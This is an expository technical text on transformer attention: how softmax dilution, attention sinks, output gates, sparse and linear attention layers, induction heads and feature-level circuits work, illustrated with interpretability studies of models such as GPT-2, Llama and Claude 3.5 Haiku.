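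A model cannot increase the lead without limit, because the size of its vectors and matrices bounds the scores. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) contains a proof. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, the largest possible lead is 10, and a token with that lead over about 22,000 competitors gets a weight of only one half. According to the same paper, dilution need not change what a layer contributes. If the values of the irrelevant tokens are close to zero, the head's output shrinks but keeps its direction, and a later rescaling step can restore its size.

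In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters for search. The model read a collection of documents and a question, then wrote the four-digit code of the document that answered it. It chose correctly for 95.8% of the questions with 500 documents, but for only 0.2% with 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. In layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit, the part of the attention output that came from the relevant document fell from 91% of the total size to 1%. The output as a whole shrank by only 36%, so later layers received a vector of fairly normal size that consisted almost entirely of information from the wrong documents.

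The softmax was only part of the cause, because with more documents the relevant one also stopped getting the highest score for most questions. At least one head in layer 19 scored it highest for 98% of the questions with 500 documents, but for only 8% with 10,000. A results table in the same paper lists values near 100% for this measure at every number of documents, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis.

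One remedy multiplies all scores by s log N, where N is now the number of documents and s a constant that the model learns. A lead of Δ then becomes sΔ log N, and the weight becomes

w = 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

As long as sΔ is greater than 1, adding competitors no longer reduces the weight. In the search model, this change raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, although the relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in layer 19. Letting the later layers read only the 256 documents with the highest scores in layer 16 worked about as well. A conventional search system built from the same base model reached 20.2% with 10,000 documents, down from 95.5% with 500. Much of the decline therefore comes from the task, since a larger collection contains more documents that nearly answer the question.

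Sharper attention helps some tasks more than others. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling raised a full-attention model's accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 92% to 98% on finding one of several planted facts, but only from 17% to 19% on following a chain of variable assignments. *AdaRoPE* also argues against using one scaling factor for all heads, because heads differ in how concentrated their attention should be.

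### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no token in the context is relevant to it. In many models, such a head puts most of its weight on the first token, which researchers then call an attention sink. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it, and because many models begin each text with the same marker, which has no content. If the value vector at that token is close to zero, a head that gives it 95% of the weight adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

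*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) describes two heads from earlier research that fit this account. One head in Google's Gemma 7B acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Another, in Llama 2 7B, spreads its attention over computer code but on Wikipedia text attends almost only to the first token.

Ran-Milo also proves that softmax attention needs a sink for a simple task of this kind. The model has to output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. Suppose the text is the opening marker, tokens A and B, and the trigger. At B, the output has to be zero. If the head gives A substantial weight there, the value of A must be close to zero, but then the head cannot include A in the average when it reaches the trigger. The same reasoning rules out substantial weight on B, so nearly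 all the weight has to go to the marker. Attention can solve the task without a sink if it replaces the softmax with a function that can return zero for every token.

The proof covers attention-only models that solve this task almost perfectly. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. It shows that a sink can be necessary, but the claim that sinks in large models exist for this reason rests on observations like those in Gemma and Llama. An experiment in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* also supports this claim. Small models gave the first token 31.6% of their attention on average when they had to predict a token at every position, but 4.9% when training scored only their answer to a final question. They answered about equally well in both cases. The second kind of training scored fewer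 positions, so a head less often had to produce something harmless.

Ran-Milo and colleagues worked out how the smallest GPT-2 creates its sink. Its queries include a learned constant, the query bias, which is the same for every token. Part of each score is therefore the dot product of this bias with the key, and that part favours the same positions whichever token the query comes from. The first layer's MLP turns the position vector of position 1 into a vector with a few extremely large numbers, which researchers call massive activations. The key matrices of later layers convert these numbers into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias, so almost every later query gives position 1 a high score.

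The team tested this on 300 excerpts of 40 tokens each, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. The table shows the average attention weight on position 1 from tokens in the second half of each excerpt. If attention were split evenly, this would be about 3%.

| Change to the model | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 25.1% |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 1.7% |
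| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Blank out the embedding of the first token | 56.1% |
| Zero the part of the key matrices that reads the three largest numbers | 36.7% |
| Zero three random parts of the same size | 56.3% |

The effect depends on the first token's position signal, regardless of which token it is. The query bias accounts for only about half of the effect. The circuit is specific to this kind of model. Many models have sinks but no query bias, and others have sinks but no position vectors, so these models must produce sinks in some other way.

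Attention sinks make it harder to infer a model's priorities from its attention weights. In GPT-2, the position that receives more than half of the attention would receive it regardless of which word was there.

### Letting a head output nothing

A gate on a head's output removes most of the sink. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each number in the output by its own gate value between 0 and 1. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, averaged over all layers. The average gate value was 0.12. When the researchers restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, the first token still received 45.1% of the attention.

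The gate also reduced massive activations, lowering their average maximum from 1,053 to 94. Placing the gate on the values instead of the head's output lowered it to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A model can therefore have an attention sink without massive activations, even though they are part of the circuit in GPT-2.

The gate made a large difference on long texts, but only after the models were extended to handle longer texts than they had trained on. Qiu and colleagues used RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which a model has to find or track items in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, the longest texts in their training, models with and without the gate scored almost the same, 79.8 and 79.5. The team then extended both to 128,000 tokens by changing the RoPE rotation speeds. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. Even at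 32,000 tokens, the ungated model now scored only 37.9, compared with 72.9 for the gated one. The researchers hypothesize that sinks did little harm at lengths the model had trained on, but made it less able to handle changed rotations.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) found that the gate selectively weakens what a head writes, rather than shrinking everything equally. In a gated model with about a billion parameters, patterns closely tied to the sink kept 74% of their share of the variation in the output, while patterns unrelated to it kept 94%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and the global layers of Kimi K3 use the same gate.

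DeepSeek-V4 instead gives each head a learned number z and adds e^z to the total by which the softmax divides. In the earlier example with "Sally", "smiled" and "she", the scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 gave weights that added up to 1. With z = 3, the weights would be 0.24, 0.03 and 0.09, which add up to only 0.36. This lets the head output little, but it does not fix dilution. When Gollapudi and colleagues added such a term to their search model, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.2% to 2.5%.

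It is not yet clear whether gates eliminate attention sinks at a million tokens. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (September 2026), published measurements in gated models stop at 128,000 tokens. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K3 covers a million tokens but gives benchmark scores, which do not show where the attention went. The September paper's own experiments cannot answer the question because they used models with about a million parameters and inputs of at most 768 tokens. In these models the gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but the share in ungated models ranged from 9% to 46% between training runs. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, so the test provides little evidence about gates that have learned to close. The paper sets out thresholds for a future test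 of Kimi K3.

### Which tokens a layer can reach

Most of the leading open models of 2026 restrict or replace full attention in at least some layers to limit the computation and memory that long texts require. This changes the context available at each position.

| Type of layer | What a position can read | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Every earlier token | Largest K2-Horizon model; 24 of 93 layers in Kimi K3 |
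| Sliding window | Only the most recent tokens | DeepSeek-V4, alongside compressed attention |
| Sparse attention | Only the entries that a selection step picks | DeepSeek-V4 |
| Linear attention | A fixed-size summary of all earlier tokens | 69 of 93 layers in Kimi K3; AliceAI-Foundation-80B |

In a sliding-window layer, text outside the window can still have an influence, but only through intermediate positions. With a window of 1,000 tokens, information from 3,500 tokens back needs at least four of these layers, each copying it part of the way. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, borrows two terms from research on networks that pass information along graphs. Under-reaching means there are too few layers for the information to arrive. Over-squashing means the information arrives but has to share a fixed-size vector with too much else.

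A window can also cut a model off from its attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an earlier experiment in which a model kept only recent tokens in its cache. Its predictions stayed good until the first few tokens dropped out, then became far worse. Keeping just four of the initial tokens made the predictions good again.

Sparse attention can reach distant text directly, but it must select which parts to read. In one of DeepSeek-V4's two kinds of attention layer, the model first uses learned weights to merge the cached vectors of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. A lightweight scoring step, the indexer, then compares the current position with all entries and selects those that score highest, and the main attention reads only those. The other kind of layer merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all entries.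 Both kinds also read the most recent tokens uncompressed, partly because a position cannot yet use the entry for its own block. With a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs.

Selection limits dilution. If a layer reads 1,000 entries, an entry whose score leads each of the others by 5 gets a weight of 0.13, whether the text has ten thousand tokens or a million. But an entry that the indexer misses has no direct influence in that layer, whereas full attention would have given it at least a small weight.

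Linear attention keeps no separate record of each token. A head in such a layer has a table of numbers S, the state, which it updates as it reads. In simplified form, the update for a token with key k and value v is

S_new = S + kᵀ(v − kS)

The head writes only the difference between the new value and kS, the value that the state currently returns for this key. Suppose the state is empty and the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 1). A query of (1, 0) then returns (3, 1). If a later token has the same key and the value (5, 1), the head adds the difference (2, 0), and the query returns (5, 1). If the head had added the whole second value instead, the query would have returned (8, 2).

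Overlapping keys interfere with each other. If the next token has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 1), the state returns the right value for the new key, but the query (1, 0) now returns (3.8, 1.24) instead of (5, 1). A state with 128 rows can hold at most 128 keys that do not overlap, and a long text has many more tokens, so the head also lets old content fade. In Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) names as one of the model's two main architectural changes, each row of the state fades at its own rate. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compared Kimi Delta Attention with Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3-Next, which uses a single rate for the whole head. In test models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, separate rates improved mathematics scores by two to six percentage points.

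Because a fixed-size state cannot preserve everything, both Kimi K3 and the AliceAI model follow every three linear layers with one layer of full attention. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Kimi K3 uses no position embeddings. It does not need them because the linear layers process tokens in order, so "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" produce different states. The full-attention layers can then use the order information that the linear layers write into the residual stream.

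### How well models use distant text

A long context window only guarantees that a model can accept a long text. On Gollapudi and colleagues' search task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, found the right document for 95.0% of the questions when given 500 documents and 16.2% when given 10,000. Dilution of attention is a plausible explanation, but it has not been established because the model's attention weights are not public. The conventional search system's performance declined almost as much.

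Models look more capable on easier tests. MSA-4B, which was built for very long texts, is almost perfect at finding a "needle", a single fact planted in a long text, but it succeeded on only 16.0% of the questions in the search task with 10,000 documents. A needle usually stands out from the text around it, while the search collection contained up to 24 misleadingly similar documents for every question. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that its strongest model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with a million tokens, but such a score is weak evidence of how well a model can search among similar documents.

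Results also depend on where the information is in the text. *FocuSFT* (2026) explains that models tend to give more attention to the beginning and end of a text than to the middle, whatever the content. In a 4,096-token record of a model working through a task, only 13.5% of the attention from the response went to the content of the context after ordinary fine-tuning. A training method designed to counter this raised the share to 41.4%. The figures come from a single sample, and attention weights do not measure influence, but the increase suggests that the share depends on training as well as architecture.

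Instructions at the start of a long session also compete with the rest of the text for attention. *LaPA²* (2025) shows that if all positions have the same average score, the attention on an opening passage of fixed length falls in inverse proportion to the length of the text. A 200-token instruction would get 20% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in a text of 100,000. Trained heads can score an instruction much higher than average, and a model can repeat the instruction in its own later text, which puts a copy closer to the new tokens. Otherwise, an aim stated only at the beginning would have less effect on each new token as the text grows.

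## How heads in successive layers work together

A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that the first layer's heads have already written to, so it can use information that no single token contains, such as the fact that a word came right after "Aunt". In the best-studied case, heads in successive layers work together to repeat something from earlier in the text.

### What each layer adds

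Elhage and colleagues compared models with zero, one and two attention layers and no MLPs. The model with no attention layers predicts from the current token alone, so after "Aunt" it always gives the same probabilities. Larger transformers contain this calculation too, because the current token's embedding stays in the residual stream all the way to the logits.

One attention layer adds skip-trigrams, which are rules that predict the next token from the current token and one earlier token anywhere in the text. In the "keep … in mind" rule, for example, "keep" and "in" predict "mind". Another rule raises the logit of "nes" after "K" in a text that mentions Israel, because the Israeli parliament is the Knesset. Many skip-trigrams copy earlier text. For example, the models had a single token for "Ralph" with a space before it, but two tokens, "R" and "alph", for the name without the space.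 Some heads attended from "R" back to the single-token name and predicted "alph".

These rules are fixed in the parameters, which limits what information they can use from a new text. In "Aunt Sally met Cousin Mary. Later, Aunt", a head in a one-layer model can attend from the last "Aunt" to first names and copy them, because first names often follow "Aunt". But "Sally" and "Mary" are both first names, and the vector at "Sally" doesn't encode that the previous token was "Aunt". *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the general version of this problem unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can.

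### Three kinds of composition

In composition, a later head uses what an earlier head has written. Let u(i) be the vector that the earlier head adds at position i, and x(i) the rest of the residual stream there. If we ignore rescaling, the later head's score is

score(i, j) = [x(i) + u(i)] W_Q W_Kᵀ [x(j) + u(j)]ᵀ / √d_k

Multiplying this out gives four terms. The term with x(i) and x(j) is the score the later head would compute without the earlier one. The other three contain the earlier head's output on the query side, the key side or both. That output can also enter the value, which does not appear in the score.

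| Kind | Where the earlier head's output enters | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The query at the current position | What the later head matches |
| K-composition | The key at an earlier position | What that position can be found by |
| V-composition | The value at an earlier position | What the later head copies from there |

V-composition joins two steps of copying into one longer step. Suppose an early head at "Sally" gives "Aunt" a weight of 0.9, and a later head at the end of the text gives "Sally" a weight of 0.8. Together they move information from "Aunt" to the end with a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has 4,096 heads but more than eight million pairs of heads in different layers, so virtual heads could contribute a great deal. In the two-layer model that Elhage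 and colleagues analyzed, removing the contribution of all virtual heads made little difference to the loss, but they suspect that larger models use them more.

Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which can make its attention weights hard to interpret. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at the "a". The later head's key at "a" contained those features, and this head tends to connect places that do not belong together.

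When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used each of the 51 other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27. These swaps support the explanation of the later head. The researchers do not report removing the earlier head, so the evidence for its part is that it writes the same features that the later head reads.

### Copying "Sally" in two steps

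Elhage and colleagues found that their small two-layer model used composition mainly for one purpose, which this text can illustrate: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Aunt" is at positions 5 and 14 and "Sally" is at position 6.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. At "Sally", for example, it adds a vector that means "the previous token was Aunt".

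A head in the second layer then compares the current token with these marks. At the second "Aunt", the head's query represents "Aunt", and its keys represent what came before each position.

| Position | Token | Mark left by the first head | Matches "Aunt"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | visiting | After "loved" | No |
| 5 | Aunt | After "visiting" | No |
| 6 | Sally | After "Aunt" | Yes |
| 7 | . | After "Sally" | No |
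| 14 | Aunt | After "," | No |

The match makes the head attend to "Sally" rather than the earlier "Aunt". If the score for "Sally" is 5 higher than each of the other 13 scores, "Sally" gets 92% of the weight. The head's OV circuit then copies the identity of "Sally" to position 14, which raises the logit of "Sally" as the next token. This is K-composition because the first step affects the second through the key.

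The second head is called an induction head, after inductive reasoning. "Sally" followed "Aunt" before, so it will probably follow "Aunt" again. If no mark matches, the head attends to the first token, which serves as an attention sink. The matching rule does not depend on the particular tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

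The model writes the mark at "Sally" before a second "Aunt" appears, and the KV cache keeps it for later use. A transformer can therefore prepare information well before using it. But this doesn't require any expectation about how the text will continue, because the previous-token head leaves a mark at every position, and most marks are never matched.

Heads can also produce the same behaviour through Q-composition, in which the earlier head's output enters the later head's query. An early head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and copies its position, 5. A later head shifts this by one and attends to position 6. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream. According to *Induction heads*, an illustrated guide to the mechanism, this version seems to form less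 easily. It also needs position information that heads can copy, which rotary embeddings do not put into the residual stream.

Real induction heads often match more than one token. In the model Elhage and colleagues studied, two of the induction heads use a head that attends to the last several tokens, in addition to a previous-token head. They first reported that the induction heads relied on a single previous-token head, because a software error had hidden the other connections. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports that some induction heads respond to long matches and others to short ones, which helps explain why a model has so many that seem redundant.

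An induction head can also combine several matches. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" twice and "Aunt Mary" once, and the head scores all three names equally, "Sally" gets two thirds of the weight. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that this counting is the limiting case of very sharp attention. When attention is less sharp, the same two-layer circuit can also give some weight to partial matches, much as older language models fell back on shorter phrases when a long one was rare.

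### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning means a model uses the text in front of it to improve its predictions, without changing its parameters. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it. The team measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, and tracked it during the training of 34 models.

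In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 was less than 0.15 after roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training. It rose to about 0.4 by roughly 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appeared in the same short period. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

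The changes in individual predictions are also those a copying rule would cause. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs repeatedly. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point.

Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position. This let "Aunt" match "Sally" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning disappeared when the team removed the induction heads.

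The team described its evidence for large models as correlational. It had not removed heads from its full-size models, and it had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. Other forms of composition could also have emerged at the same time and contributed to the effect.

Later research showed that the result depends on how one defines in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave 12 models ten examples of a task and then a new case to solve. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task. Adding that output to a run without examples can make the model perform the task.

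In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads clearly reduced accuracy. On the 2022 loss measure, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models. Accuracy and the loss measure therefore capture different abilities, and the loss measure is a poor guide to how well a model learns a task from examples.

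Yin and Steinhardt also found that some function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but the reverse never happened. They speculated that copying helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by training a billion-parameter model with much less reward for copying. They left a token out of the loss whenever an earlier pair of tokens made it predictable by induction, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens.

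| Test | Ordinary training | Copying left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated random sequence (after 5,000 steps) | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Tasks with new answers, standard examples (end of training) | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Same tasks, answer absent from the examples (end of training) | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on the first test, where accuracy was 93.5%. In the other two rows, the model must produce an answer itself, such as the capital of Egypt after examples for Greece and China. The model with weak copying learned these tasks about as well, and did better when it couldn't pick up the answer from the examples. This kind of learning therefore does not require a sharp rise in copying. However, the modified model still had some weaker induction heads, so the experiment does not show that a model can do without them. The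 main results also come from only one training run for each method.

Induction heads remain important where a task depends on repetition. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced the performance of two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with three billion parameters performed much worse without them but stayed above chance.

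### Explaining a score by pairs of features

The two-step account is precise for small models without MLPs. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism is more complex in larger models, where queries and keys can represent much more than a token's identity. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find out what queries and keys match on in these models.

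Researchers at Anthropic had already drawn attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other during a forward pass. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph showed that information from the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of "Sally" at the end. It could not show why any head had attended to the earlier "Sally", because the graphs used frozen attention weights.

The new method splits the residual stream at each position into features. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a vector from a small number of active directions, supplies them. If feature m has direction f(m) and strength a(m, i) at position i, the vector there is approximately the sum of all a(m, i) f(m). A head's score multiplies something computed at the query position by something computed at the key position, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

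a(m, i) a(n, j) f(m) W_Q W_Kᵀ f(n)ᵀ / √d_k

Suppose a query feature for "Aunt" has strength 2. At "Sally", a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" has strength 3 and a feature for "first name" has strength 2. If the head's matrices give the query feature a factor of 0.5 with the first of these and 0.25 with the second, the two pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1, for a score of 4. If 13 other positions each score 0, "Sally" gets 81% of the weight. Without the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, "Sally" would score 1 and get 17%. These numbers are invented, but researchers can compute the same terms for a real head and list the largest.

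The list explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute those scores too, along with the pairs that lower a score, but they have to look through the results by hand. The features also do not reconstruct each vector exactly, so part of it remains unexplained, and they do not include the effect of distance that rotary embeddings add.

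Other methods use a similar idea. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns pairs of features into weighted rules like skip-trigrams, but with features in place of tokens. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues search for small subspaces where queries and keys align to produce high attention scores.

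### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text with "Sally", and Kamath and colleagues found both steps of the induction circuit in the model. In the first step, a group of heads at "Sally" attended to the first "Aunt", mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which also responds to words such as "Mr.". These heads wrote a feature meaning "last token was Aunt" at "Sally". They have the same function as the previous-token head in the small models, but their attention scores depend on the kinds of words involved. The analysis left out the effect of position, which must matter when a text contains several titles and names.

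In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attended to "Sally" because their QK circuits favoured names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, the team selected the heads that did most to carry "Sally" to the end of the text, roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They varied the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. They left the values unchanged, so any head that still attended to "Sally" would still have copied it. When they removed the feature, the copying stopped completely, and Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

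This experiment is stronger evidence than a list of matching features, because it shows that the model needed this feature to find "Sally". It also separates predicting the type of word from retrieving the word itself, since Haiku could still predict that an aunt's name should come next but could no longer retrieve the name used in the text. It is unclear exactly what was done to the feature, because the description of the experiment mentions removing it, while a caption mentions steering it negatively, which could mean pushing it below zero.

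This is a large number of heads for such a simple task. The researchers suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention of all the heads they were not changing, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. Removing a single head can therefore make it look unimportant even if it normally has a large effect on the output.

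A variant of the text contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". As in the small models, a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. Independently, features for the names of aunts and uncles in the query matched those in the key. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", contributed little. So the same heads combined the literal rule with a broader one.

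Kamath and colleagues also applied the method to other tasks, including multiple-choice questions. Given a French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). When the team weakened the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku began to predict words close to "petit" in meaning, such as "faible" (weak). Each of these studies examined a single prompt, and the researchers do not expect the heads to play only these roles in other texts.

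### Fuzzy induction

A head that matches categories can continue a pattern even if nothing in the text repeats exactly, which is called fuzzy induction. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, and the current token resembles A, the head attends to B.

Olsson and colleagues saw early signs of it in a model with 13 billion parameters. They wrote lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each colon, one head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Evenly spread attention would have given about 25%, since the four types were equally common. The same head also copied repeated random tokens, so it met the narrow definition of an induction head. The researchers suspected that it used the ordinary mechanism with more abstract features,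 but they could not yet check this.

In 2026, Luger and colleagues studied how attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku handle a rhyme. In one text, a line ended with "dream" and a later line ended with "gleam", which had not appeared before. At the last token of "gleam", an induction head attended to the line break after "dream". The table compares the features involved with those in literal copying.

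| Part of the head | Literal copying | "dream" and "gleam" |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Current token is X | "-ea" sound at the end of a line |
| Key | Token after X | Line break after an "ee" sound |
| Value | Current token is Y | Current token is a line break |
| Output | Predict Y | Predict a line break |

The head matches tokens by sound, whereas a literal induction head matches identical tokens, but both copy in the same way. The approximate matching happens entirely in the QK circuit. The head helps predict that the line ends after "gleam". That word is already in the text when the head acts, so the head does not select the rhyme, and the example is not evidence that Haiku planned it. The analysis is less conclusive than the one for "Aunt Sally", because Luger and colleagues identified the matching features but report no experiment in which they changed them.

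Many induction heads in the early layers of Haiku copied text literally, and fuzzier matching appeared in the middle layers. Some later heads matched words across languages, matched opposites, matched "aunt" with "uncle", or matched the first item of one list with the first item of another.

Copying can also become more abstract. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy whole words. Llama 2 7B splits "windowpane" into three tokens, "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, token-copying heads attend to "window", while word-copying heads attend to "ane", which carries information about the whole word.

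The researchers disabled the word-copying heads and the token-copying heads separately by replacing their outputs with their averages. Without the word-copying heads, Llama 2 7B became worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token-copying heads had the opposite effect. When the researchers disabled 32 of them and had the model repeat a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. When given a short Python loop to copy, Llama 3 8B wrote a one-line version. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B, the oldest of the four models they tested.

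## How one forward pass reaches a prediction

Induction heads reuse what a text already contains, but a model can also predict words that the text doesn't contain. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", though neither "Texas" nor "Austin" appears in the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieves the capital of Texas, within one forward pass. It also uses an answer memorised from similar sentences in its training data.

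### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers used an attribution graph, which Anthropic also drew for "Aunt Sally". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. Researchers first train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs using features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. For Haiku, this network had up to 30 million features. They then run a prompt, hold the attention weights at their original values, and add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the real model. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier features, and each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group related features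 by hand under labels such as "Texas".

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate features that favour naming a capital. These capital-naming features and the "Texas" features together activate features that favour "Austin". "Texas" therefore comes before "Austin" in the computation, although the model never writes "Texas".

The graph describes an imitation of Haiku, so the team tested it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", even though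 the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

The changes in the answers are better evidence than the changes in other features, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on features before that layer must match the graph by construction. The Sacramento result shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not how much that step normally contributes compared with the memorised shortcut, because the researchers chose how strongly to steer. Replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required stronger steering.

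*ADAG* (2026) traced a similar question in an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Steering a group of features labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had completed the first step but not the second. Steering the "Dallas Texas" group had a weaker effect. "Austin" remained the most likely answer at 52.7%, followed by "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta". Steering several other groups hardly changed the answer.

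### Choosing option B

The second case depends on where the model attends, which the Dallas graph does not explain. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered three options: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The reply began with "Answer: (", and Haiku continued with "B". As with "Aunt Sally", an ordinary attribution graph showed that the information came from the "B" in the question, but not why the model attended to that letter instead of "A" or "C".

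The team's account has four steps:

1. Attention copies the letter "B" to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active at "1945".
3. At the end of the prompt, heads attend to "1945" because their queries match this feature, and their OV circuits copy the letter.
4. The copied letter leads later heads to attend to the "B" token itself.

Splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features supported the third step. Part of the match between query and key came from a constant in the query, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any text. The match was stronger when the context required a multiple-choice answer.

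To test this, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature in the heads' keys at the tokens of option B. In two further tests, they also added the feature to the tokens of option A or option C. Haiku's answer shifted with these changes, so the feature helps determine which letter the heads retrieve.

Haiku thus evaluates each option at that option's position in the text and uses the result later. It can do this because the question comes before the options. If the options came first, the causal mask would prevent the vector at "1945" from containing any information about the question, and the model would have to compare the options with the question at a later position.

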